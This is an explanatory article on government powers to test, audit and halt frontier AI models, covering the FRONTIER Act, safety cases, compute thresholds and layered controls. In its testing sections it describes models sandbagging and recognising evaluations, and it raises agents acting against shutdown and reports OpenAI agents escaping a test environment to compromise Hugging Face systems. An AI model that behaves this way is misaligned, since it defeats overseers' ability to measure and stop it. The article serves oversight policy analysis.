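# Evaluation, audit and shutdown powers over frontier AI models

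## What evaluation, audit and shutdown powers are

Evaluation, audit and shutdown powers are legal powers that let a government test the most capable AI models, have outsiders check the companies that build them, and halt a model in an emergency. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. An audit is an outside check of whether a developer's claims are true and whether its procedures and safeguards are what it says they are. A shutdown power determines who may stop a model and on what grounds.

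*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes frontier models as the most capable foundation models. Foundation models are general-purpose systems that take large amounts of data and computing to build and can then power many different applications. Which models are "most capable" changes over time and is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers usually go by the amount of computing used in training. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that is not yet law, sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Ten thousand chips, each performing a quadrillion operations a second, would take a little under four months of continuous running to reach it.

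That computing threshold is a stand-in for ability. Bommasani and colleagues call such thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and want policymakers to be able to replace the metric as well as adjust the figure. The bill gives the responsible official less flexibility, with power to raise the threshold but not to lower it. The law would not cover a developer who reached the same ability with less computing.

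A dangerous capability is an ability that could contribute to mass harm, such as help with biological weapons, advanced cyberattack, or acting outside human control. The FRONTIER Act uses a related idea, "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do one of three things: provide help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evade the control of its developer or user. Risk depends on who has access to the model and behind what safeguards, as well as on what the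 model can do.

### Testing the model

A capability test measures what a model can do without safeguards. A safeguard test measures how well the refusals, filters and monitoring around the model withstand attempts to misuse it. Confusing the two can make a model seem safer than it is, because a model that refuses a question about pathogens may still be able to answer it. Government testers therefore have reason to want models without safeguards. The US testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), these developers may hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards.

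The two kinds of result also inform different decisions. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because capability tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The case for release then depended on the safeguards, which need to be tested separately.

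The result of a capability test depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability through prompting, tools or further training. A low score can be due to a weak model, weak elicitation or sandbagging, where the model or its developer deliberately keeps performance below the model's real ability. Results can also mislead because of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish test settings from real use more often, and warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

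### Checking the developer

Compliance audits and ongoing safety assessments are outside checks that seem similar. An auditor compares what a company did with what it promised to do, while an assessor judges whether those promises were good enough.

The FRONTIER Act would require a developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years to publish a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it manages catastrophic risks, and to pay a third party to audit its compliance every year. The payment could not depend on the audit's result. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to assess a developer's safety measures. The IVO would work continuously and report at least every six months.

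Suppose a company's framework commits it to test for cyberattack ability once a year, and the company does so on time. A compliance auditor would find no violation, but an IVO might notice that the company's models gain new abilities every couple of months and conclude that yearly testing is inadequate.

The IVO's standard is hard to apply, though. The bill treats risk mitigation as acceptable when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. This cost-benefit test sets no fixed limit on risk, so a very useful model could be more dangerous than a less useful one and still pass. The bill largely leaves it to each IVO to propose, in its licence application, methods for weighing medical advances against a possible mass-casualty attack, subject to any minimum requirements the regulator sets.

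### Stopping the model

A shutdown capability is the technical means to halt a model, while an emergency order is a legal command from an authority to suspend or restrict one. The phrase "kill switch" blurs this distinction. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, used it for a bill that would give the government the legal power to shut down or restrict risky models. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes a "safety brake" that is closer to an actual switch. It is a tested control outside the AI system that can pause, isolate or terminate unauthorised activity.

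The authority to order a model halted and the technical means to halt it can exist separately. An order is of little use if the developer cannot carry it out, and the technical means does nothing if the only people entitled to use it are unwilling. The FRONTIER Act as introduced provides for the order but contains little about the technical means. The means to halt a model is not among the nine subjects that a developer's framework must cover; the nearest item is "identifying and responding to" a critical safety incident.

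It also matters whether a developer has accepted a check voluntarily or the law has imposed it. A company can drop a voluntary commitment, though doing so may damage its reputation, while breaching a statutory duty brings penalties. In September 2026 the heads of the largest US technology companies signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which includes the use of external auditors and which President Trump described as "morally binding". TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) notes that the text mentions no repercussions for a company that falls short, and that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a developer that refused an IVO access to its records would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation.

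CAISI's testing agreements are voluntary too. Microsoft, which signed one in May, argued in December that government testing before release should become mandatory for the models that define the frontier.

A statute can also make companies' promises legally binding. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, mostly voluntarily. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. Developers could still change their frameworks, as long as they met minimum requirements set by the government, but they would have to publish a justification for any significant change within 30 days.

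### One model through the whole chain

Suppose the FRONTIER Act were law as introduced, and an invented company, Calloway, big enough to need an IVO, had just trained a model called Alder.

Calloway's own staff test Alder first. They have better information than anyone else will have, because they can test the model without safeguards, read the training records, and ask the colleagues who built it. Their test for cyberattack ability puts Alder below the danger threshold in Calloway's framework. Management decides on release, and Calloway publishes a transparency report with the test results. If Calloway has an agreement with CAISI, government testers may also examine Alder before release. They can tell Calloway what they find, but a voluntary agreement gives them no power to delay the release.

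The IVO then carries out an outside check, with a right of access to unredacted records, staff and systems. A few months after Alder's release, the IVO's testers put more effort into elicitation, and Alder completes attacks that Calloway's test had suggested it could not. The IVO concludes that its last report, which found Calloway's precautions adequate, no longer holds. Within seven days of that conclusion, it must send a supplemental report to Calloway and to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post the bill would create. If it also determines that Alder poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

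Those three words are the trigger, the finding that allows an authority to act. In the sponsors' summary (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026), they are the basis for both the IVO's referral and the government's order. The brief definition, a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending", seems to leave the Secretary a good deal of discretion.

Only the Secretary can make the official finding. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but does not need their agreement, and may decline to act on a referral from the IVO or act without one. The information at this stage is mostly second-hand: the IVO's report, any incident reports from Calloway, and perhaps a technical assessment by the department. A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination, but a final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons, and the department must first apply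 any methods it has published for judging such risks.

The Secretary now issues a provisional order. Calloway normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too imminent. The order could restrict only some uses of Alder, such as barring outside customers from using it as an autonomous coding agent, and leave everything else running. It takes effect when the government serves it on Calloway, and by default it also covers fine-tuned versions of Alder and later models trained in substantial part on Alder's outputs. Calloway's engineers carry out the order with whatever shutdown capability they have.

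A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. Calloway has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. If both sides use all their time, the Secretary has five days left to issue a final order before the provisional order lapses. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time. Calloway can challenge the final order in federal court, but the order stays in force during the challenge unless the court suspends it.

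To reopen Alder, Calloway adds monitoring, restricts the tools that Alder can use, has the IVO test the new arrangement, and applies to the Secretary to lift the order. The Secretary must answer within 14 days, and must lift the order if Calloway has met its conditions or if Alder's return would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk. Alder may be as capable as it was when a capability test led the government to close it, because the decision to reopen it rests on a test of the safeguards. The order also lapses if the Secretary makes no new finding before the 90 days are up, even if nothing has been fixed.

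### The testing bodies and the origins of the idea

Four organisations do much of the testing and oversight of frontier models.

- CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the US Commerce Department, and tests models for cyber, biological and chemical risks under voluntary agreements with developers. It was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives its current name, which appeared after a presidential order told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".
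- The UK's AI Security Institute, now part of the Cabinet Office, researches the risks of advanced AI and develops and tests ways to reduce them.
- The EU AI Office, a part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.
- METR, a non-profit research organisation in California, tests how well frontier models carry out long tasks on their own.

The idea of combining these powers in one scheme is only a few years old. Research papers in 2023 proposed testing models for extreme risks and letting regulators act on the results. California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The report he then commissioned from Bommasani and colleagues backed independent checks on developers under the motto "trust but verify". In Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*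 (2026), a discussion draft from June 2026, included a section on IVO audits and assessments. The FRONTIER Act grew out of that effort, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on July 23, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees the same day.

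## Why a power to stop a model depends on tests that work

In the Calloway example, the Secretary of Commerce could halt Alder because a tester had found something wrong with it. Without that finding, the Secretary would have had to either leave every model running or halt some of them on a guess. Two groups of researchers worked out this dependence on testing in 2023, and Microsoft's December 2026 proposals are still based on it.

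### The case as researchers first made it

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) described evaluation as "critical governance infrastructure". It compared AI with food, drugs, cars and airliners, where safety rules rely on some way of assessing the risks of a new product. The paper proposed testing AI models for dangerous capabilities and for a tendency to use them harmfully, which it called alignment evaluation. The results would feed a risk assessment, which would inform or even bind decisions on whether to delay or pause a training run, or hold back or end a release.

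This scheme relies mostly on the capability test, because Shevlane and colleagues expect thorough alignment tests to be the hardest to build. They note that a chatbot's statement that it doesn't object to a shutdown is no evidence of how it would behave with a real chance to prevent one. Their suggested rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that its goals are wrong.

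Two months later, in *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued that dangerous abilities can appear without the developer noticing, both during development and after release, so rules that do not require enough testing before release may fail. They said a regulator would need safety standards, reporting duties that let it see what developers are doing, and some means of enforcement, possibly including licences.

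If copies of a model can spread beyond its developer's control, the model has to be tested before release for a power to stop it to matter. Meta announced its LLaMA model in February 2023 and gave the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, only to researchers who applied. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites. After that, an order to Meta could have stopped Meta's own copy but not the others.

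By December 2026 the idea was part of corporate policy. Microsoft wrote, "Reliable testing is the foundation for understanding AI and making governance decisions". It proposed that companies test their own models, qualified outsiders assess them, and governments test for the most consequential risks. The results would determine what may proceed and with what safeguards.

Relying this heavily on tests is a problem if the tests are poor. In a call for research proposals, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy described "if-then commitments", which are promises to take a given precaution if a model reaches a given ability. These appeal to people who disagree about how fast AI will advance, since the precaution isn't required until a model reaches that ability. But they need accurate evaluations to work, and Open Philanthropy judged that capability evaluations "are not on track for the role they are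 expected to play".

### When a suspension is worth its cost

A simple rule from decision theory shows how much accuracy matters. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, L the loss that a suspension would avert if it is, and C the cost of the suspension. Then the authority should suspend the model when

p × L > C, or equivalently when p > C / L.

L is usually smaller than the total harm the model could do. If copies are already in circulation, or a rival's model has the same abilities, halting this one prevents little harm. C includes the developer's lost revenue and everything that customers can no longer do with the model. A test affects the decision only by changing p, so it is worth running if its result could move p across C / L.

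Suppose 5 out of 100 models are dangerous. A weak test catches 60% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. A strong test catches 95% and wrongly flags 2%. The numbers are invented, and the fractions are averages.

| | No test | Weak test | Strong test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models flagged | 0 | 3 | 4.75 |
| Dangerous models missed | 5 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Safe models flagged | 0 | 9.5 | 1.9 |
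| Share of flags that are right | none raised | 24% | 71% |
| Chance that an unflagged model is dangerous | 5% | 2.3% | 0.3% |

About three out of four of the weak test's flags fall on safe models, so whether it is worth using depends on the stakes. Suppose a suspension costs $1 billion and averts a $10 billion loss if the model is dangerous, so that the threshold C / L is 10%. Without a test, every model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, so the authority leaves them all running and the expected loss is $50 billion. With the weak test, it halts 12.5 models at a cost of $12.5 billion and loses $20 billion to the two dangerous models it misses, for a total of $32.5 billion. The weak test is therefore worth using here, even though most of the suspensions it leads to are mistakes. The strong test brings the total down to about $9 billion.

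If the averted loss is only $2 billion, the threshold rises to 50%. A flag from the strong test still justifies a suspension, but a flag from the weak test does not, because a flagged model has only a 24% chance of being dangerous. If the loss is $100 billion, the threshold is 1%, and the authority should halt every untested model. It should also halt models that pass the weak test, because they still have a 2.3% chance of being dangerous. The strong test would let 93 of the 100 models go ahead. The weak test therefore doesn't change the authority's decision when the stakes are low or very high.

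This also depends on how common dangerous models are, which nobody knows. If 1 in 100 were dangerous, even the strong test's flags would be right only about a third of the time.

### What a failed attempt can prove

The two kinds of error have different causes. When a model completes a dangerous task in a test, the testers have seen that it has the ability, but they may still be wrong about the danger because the test simplifies the real task. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without. If the novices with access do much better, the test shows that the model helps with the simulation. It takes a further argument to show that the model would help as much in a real laboratory, with real materials and no supervision.

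When a model fails a test, the testers learn less than when it succeeds, because they know only that it failed with those prompts, those tools and that much effort. Shevlane and colleagues point out that GPT-3 had been out for many months before researchers showed that the unchanged model performed much better when it worked through a problem in steps. Anderljung and colleagues list other ways to raise a finished model's abilities, such as further training on specialised data or access to a search engine. They consider it "nearly impossible" to test exhaustively for everything a general-purpose model might be good at.

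Even with perfect elicitation, a run of failures can only put an upper limit on a model's likely success rate. Suppose testers set a model the same cyberattack task 100 times and it fails every time. If its true success rate is r and the tries are independent, the chance of 100 failures in a row is (1 − r)^100. This chance is 5% when r = 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or just under 3%. At any higher rate, the testers would see at least one success more than 95% of the time, so they can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no more than about 3%.

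Even a 3% success rate would give an attacker who makes 100 attempts about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To lower the upper bound on the success rate to 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 failures in a row. This may be practical for short questions, but it is much harder for tasks that take a model hours and need people to set up and check.

Sandbagging invalidates even this bound. The calculation assumes that the tries are independent and that the model's success rate is the same in the test as in real use. If the model recognises the test and deliberately fails, all 100 failures have the same cause, and 10,000 more would reveal nothing about its success rate in real use. Weak elicitation causes a similar problem, since repeating a bad prompt 100 times mostly measures the prompt. Shevlane and colleagues raised the possibility that a model could deliberately behave well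 under evaluation as a reason not to rely on behavioural tests alone, and experiments have since measured both sandbagging and evaluation awareness.

This matters for releases as well as suspensions. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI justify releasing models partly by pointing to upper bounds on the models' risk. A benchmark can supply such a bound only while models fail it. Once a model passes, its developer needs a harder benchmark or a different argument. One idea in the essay is to test models on problems nobody has solved yet, though AI now solves some of those too.

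### Putting the burden on the developer

If tests cannot prove that a model is harmless, the law has to decide who bears the burden of proof. A safety case puts it on the developer, who must present a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms write safety cases, and in 2024 researchers including Joshua Clymer and Mikita Balesni adapted the idea to advanced AI.

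A developer might claim, for instance, that a model offered to specific customers with specific filters will not materially help anyone build a biological weapon. It then has to break that claim into smaller ones it can support. It might argue that the model lacks the knowledge, or that the filters block it, in which case the developer needs evidence about the filters and about how quickly staff would notice a breach. A reviewer looks for any step in the argument that does not hold.

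Suppose the law tolerates a success rate of at most 1%, and the evidence is again the 100 failures, which give an upper bound of 3%. Under an emergency power, the government has to show that the model is dangerous. The bound doesn't show that, so the model keeps running. If the law instead requires a safety case, the developer has to show that the rate is below 1%. A bound of 3% is too high to do so, and the release has to wait.

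Requiring approval also changes a developer's incentives. A developer that faces only emergency orders has some reason not to look hard for dangerous abilities, because an ability nobody has found cannot trigger an order. If it needs approval, it has a reason to gather evidence, which it can usually do more cheaply than anyone else. Along these lines, Shevlane and colleagues suggested that a developer should share its reasons for considering a release safe alongside the test results, and that a mature system might require an auditor's or regulator's approval before a risky training run.

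But a safety case still depends on good tests. The developer chooses the evidence, and a reviewer who cannot repeat the tests may mistake weak elicitation for a weak model. Shevlane and colleagues also warn that a developer could train a model to pass the evaluations, and compare this with Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. They suggest keeping some tests private, which helps if a developer has trained on the public ones, but not if the model can tell it is being tested. When tests are poor, putting the burden of proof on the developer also delays safe models. In the earlier example, a rule that held back every model flagged by the weak test would delay 9.5 safe models to catch 3 dangerous ones.

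The case for some of the 2025 releases already depended on added safeguards such as filters and monitoring, but tests of safeguards have the same weakness as tests of ability. One successful attack proves that a filter can fail, while a month without one may only mean that the testers were not good enough.

### Why training compute cannot stand in for a test

Because testing is this hard, lawmakers might prefer to rely on something they can count, such as training compute. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, and a model cannot change the figure by underperforming on purpose, as it can with a test score. Anderljung and colleagues proposed a very large amount of compute as a first way to identify models that might be dangerous, and mentioned 10^26 operations as a figure that would probably exceed the compute used for any model trained by 2023. They also wrote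 that the definition should eventually include other factors, because better data and algorithms can produce a leading model too.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 operations, the threshold in several bills. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese summary of the disclosure, he also thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without a single training run above 10^26.

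The disclosure covers only "most" of Anthropic's models, and a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) guessed that the largest ones exceeded the figure. As backslashN noted, the figure does include the later stages of training. The disclosure also comes from one company with an interest in the debate. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for a lower threshold of 10^25.

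A compute threshold is in effect a very crude test that misses some capable models and flags some harmless ones, and lowering it would reduce the misses but add false alarms. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, raised the concern about false alarms on November 30. In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argues that a 10^25 threshold would burden smaller developers and estimates that it is about a hundredth of the compute leading models use. That estimate looks doubtful after what Kaplan disclosed four days later, but Sacks's worry about small developers may still be right.

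Other measurements taken during training have similar problems. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies pace themselves partly by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan objects mainly that this measure misses what models gain from the second stage, reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of combined capability tests, against 149 for o3, so a cap on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. 凤凰网 reports a further objection from Kaplan: a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, since customers do not pay for it. To look worse on capability tests, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

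Comparisons between the two companies are rough because the companies measure loss on different data, and because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's in their public one. The comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3 is more reliable because both are OpenAI models. It also uses test scores, without which nobody could have known that the loss figures were misleading.

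Compute can still help decide which developers have to submit models for testing. A crude threshold does less damage there, because a false alarm leads only to some unnecessary testing. An unnecessary suspension does far more harm, and the compute figure doesn't show what the model can do.

### Acting before the tests are good

GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on how California is carrying out its frontier AI law, SB 53, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers may entrench rules that do not work if they respond too early, but may leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. Each side of this dilemma leads to an objection to making everything depend on tests.

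One view is that good tests will arrive too late, so caps or bans should come first. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support a California bill of this kind and have advised one of its co-sponsors. From April 2027, the bill would limit the share of computing that the largest developers may use for frontier AI research and development, and make them wait a set period before using a new model to automate that work. Neither rule depends on anyone finding a dangerous ability first. The purpose is to slow development and gain time for safety research.

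Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, also endorses the bill, after some hesitation. A year earlier, Mowshowitz would have opposed it because of the risk of clumsy or overly aggressive implementation. The prospect of AI systems building their own successors, perhaps in less than a year, changed that position.

The decision rule supports this objection when the possible loss is much larger than the cost of a suspension. If the possible loss is $100 billion and a suspension costs $1 billion, the rule requires halting all the untested models. If the loss is also irreversible, waiting for a better test could mean giving up the chance to prevent it, so anyone who believes the stakes are that high is right not to wait.

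A cap also needs tests, though a little later, because somebody has to decide how tight it should be and when to relax it. Under SB 27, as Mowshowitz describes it, the government would move the limits over time, and it would need some measure of ability or risk to do that sensibly. Pachocki's proposal has companies stay below each limit until they reach a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, and somebody would have to check that they had reached it. A permanent ban would not need these tests, but it would also give up whatever the 95 safe models would have been good for.

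Caps can also fail if capable models need less computing than governments assumed, because secret projects become easier to run. According to backslashN, this is bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. SB 27 is less vulnerable to this problem because it limits how a few very large companies use computing they openly own.

Most of the people involved want both limits and tests. *Microsoft warns AI companies can't be trusted to police themselves* (Giella, 2026) lists legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities as the first of Microsoft's five steps and government evaluations as the second. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to combine testing and auditing with a speed limit. The combination makes sense if the extra time is used to improve the tests.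 SB 27's waiting period would let evaluators examine a new model before it speeds up work on the next one, but if nobody uses a cap to improve the tests, the authority will be in the same position a year later.

The opposite objection is that without good tests the government should not act at all. The strongest evidence for this is the 24% figure, which means that an authority relying on the weak test would be wrong in about three suspensions out of four. Each mistake would take a product away from customers who depend on it. After a few such mistakes, developers would fight every order and courts might stop trusting the authority's findings. Under the decision rule, the authority should also leave the models alone if the losses at stake are modest.

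But inaction also has an expected cost, which was $50 billion in the first version of the example, where even the weak test saved $17.5 billion. The objection also leaves out measures short of a full suspension. Microsoft wants legislation to set up graduated measures in advance, from demands for information, further testing, monitoring or conditions on release to restrictions on access to computing power if necessary. Cheaper measures need less evidence to justify them. Suppose that barring one risky use of a model costs $100 million and averts half of the $10 billion loss. The threshold is then 2%, so barring that use is justified even for an untested model with a 5% chance of being dangerous.

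The least burdensome measures also improve the tests. SB 53 relies on this. It lets companies design their own precautions but requires them to disclose the evidence, and it gives government bodies the power to check their claims. If a government did nothing until it had good tests, it would lose one way of developing them.

Some evidence comes from incidents rather than tests. GovAI's report notes that models have already exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to external databases. Like a success in a test, such an incident shows that the ability exists, so an authority can respond without a reliable evaluation. But it will be responding after the first harm, and it will still need a test to detect the same ability in a later model that has not yet used it.

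## How layered control schemes are put together

No test can prove a model harmless, so designers of control schemes put several checks in a row and add safeguards, each meant to catch what another misses. This is called layered control. Microsoft published one of the most complete recent designs in December 2026. It starts with three layers of testing, sets restrictions based on the results, and adds controls on systems already in use.

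### Three layers of testing

The developer tests first, since it has the training records and the version of the model without safeguards. A qualified outside assessor tests next, and has less to gain from a good result. The government tests only for the most serious risks. It may know things the others don't, such as classified details of how weapons work. Microsoft gives governments' "sensitive data" as one reason they should examine the leading models themselves.

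In layered schemes, outside scrutiny rises with risk, and the FRONTIER Act's revenue tiers follow the same idea. A model well behind the leaders might need only its developer's own tests, while one that defines the frontier would need a government test before release. Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law* that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wants the US government to have the power to halt the release of any frontier model it considers too dangerous. Smith hopes Congress will pass a law in the first half of 2027.

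Microsoft would exempt open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to spare smaller developers rules they can't meet. This exemption leaves a large gap because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, as the spread of LLaMA showed. Testing before release therefore matters more for these models than for those that stay on a developer's servers.

Another part of the framework would partly make up for this. Microsoft expects dangerous abilities to spread beyond frontier models, and wants governments and companies to use the time before then to fix software flaws, protect infrastructure and tighten the screening of customers and genetic sequences. This could work if the delay is long enough to make these changes and the first model with a new ability is a closed one that somebody has tested.

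### How much protection the layers add

Suppose each of the three layers misses 10% of dangerous models, and that a miss by one layer makes a miss by another no more likely. The chance that a dangerous model gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Out of 1,000 dangerous models, one would get through. Now suppose that a shared fault defeats all three layers 5% of the time, and that the layers otherwise work as before. The chance becomes

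0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095, or about 5.1%.

About 51 of the 1,000 models now get through, and the shared fault accounts for 50 of them. Adding a fourth layer as good as the others would lower that rate only from 5.10% to 5.01%. Halving the shared fault would lower it to 2.6%.

Relying on the same faulty evaluation is a shared fault of this kind. Suppose Calloway, the invented developer, writes a cyberattack test with weak prompts. The assessor confirms that Calloway ran the test properly, and the government reruns it on its own computers. All three end up with the same reassuring score because they relied on the same test. Sandbagging can have the same effect even when the tests differ, if the model recognises each one as a test.

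Each layer's record on its own won't show whether the layers share a fault. Three layers that each miss 10% of dangerous models could together miss 0.1% if their misses are independent, or about 5% if half of each layer's misses come from a shared fault. A regulator could check for this by giving every layer the same set of models that it already knows to be dangerous, then counting how many of the first layer's misses the second layer also misses. That share would be about 10% if the layers are independent, and a little over half with the shared fault.

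Some of Microsoft's other proposals could make shared faults more likely. The company wants governments to build on industry's testing practices, and countries to accept each other's assessments where the methods are equivalent. That would avoid a lot of duplicate work, but if the common method misses an ability, so will every country that relies on it. Countries could agree on what counts as good evidence and still have different people design some of the tests.

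The voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 has a similar weakness. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes it as four layers of oversight, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and board oversight. Most of these checks are inside the company, so if its staff misjudge a model, the internal auditors and the board will probably rely on the same mistaken results.

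Extra layers also add false alarms. If any one of three independent layers can delay a release, and each wrongly flags 2% of safe models, the scheme delays about 6% of them. If each wrongly flags 10%, the scheme delays about 27%. This is a good reason to save the full set of tests for a few models, and to have responses to a flag that are less disruptive than a halt.

### From test results to restrictions

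Microsoft's graduated measures would give an authority several such responses. Suppose a government test shows that Calloway's model, Alder, can complete most steps of a serious cyberattack. The authority could first demand Calloway's own test records and order more tests to find out whether Alder can complete the remaining steps. It could then require stronger filters and closer monitoring, or restrict Alder to customers Calloway has vetted.

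If that wasn't enough, the authority could limit Calloway's access to computing power, which would slow the training of a successor. The most extreme option is what Microsoft calls "stronger public control". Smith indicated what this might mean in a television interview that Constantin quotes, suggesting that by 2029 or 2030 the computing for the most advanced AI might belong in a national laboratory.

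Restricting access to computing power only works if the companies that rent it out know their customers. Microsoft therefore wants providers to identify who is obtaining frontier-scale computing and who ultimately controls it. Otherwise, a restricted company could rent the same chips through a subsidiary.

Smith would also bar private companies from building AI tools meant to defeat encryption and from pursuing recursive self-improvement with no cap on computing, in which AI systems design better and better successors without real human control. Microsoft is more cautious in the framework itself, where it calls for an evidence-based conversation about whether to put the most dangerous capabilities off limits. For AI research, it proposes that people could keep using AI in research they direct, with limits that tighten as the systems work more independently. These limits also depend on evaluations,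 because someone would have to measure that independence.

### Safeguards on a running system

Controls on a running system can limit the damage when tests have missed something. They matter most for agents, AI systems that act through software tools as well as answering questions. Microsoft wants every agent to have its own identity, an accountable owner, a defined purpose, and permissions limited to its task.

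Suppose a wholesaler uses Alder as an agent to pay invoices. The agent has its own login, so the records show which actions it took, and a named manager is responsible for what it does. It can pay up to $5,000 at a time to suppliers on an approved list, but it can't add a supplier or open the payroll files. The payment system enforces these limits from outside, so they hold even if someone hides an instruction in an invoice and Alder follows it. Separate software watches for odd patterns, such as forty payments of $4,999 in an hour, and keeps a log that the agent can't edit. If something looks wrong, a safety brake outside the agent cuts off its login and freezes the pending payments.

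These controls don't require anyone to know what Alder is capable of, so they are a better backstop than a fourth test of the same kind. But they aren't fully independent of the tests. The wholesaler probably chose the permissions partly because it trusted Calloway's results, and if the monitoring software is itself an AI model, it may have some of the same blind spots as Alder.

In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how to halt AI systems, Perez (2026) gives a further reason to put the controls outside the model. A sufficiently capable agent may act against its own shutdown, and engineers can't yet rule this out with controls inside the agent. Perez concludes that regulation should rely on permissions and outside layers that don't need the agent's cooperation. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. Hugging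 Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from.

### Controlling the pace of development

Those agents did their damage during a test, so a check just before release would have come too late. Days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They argued that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the means to do it together.

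Fortune (2026) lists Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, among the signatories. Perez puts the total at 1,293. Mowshowitz writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed slowing frontier AI development because of the Hugging Face incident and AI's growing role in building its own successors. Companies could continue training models but would take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

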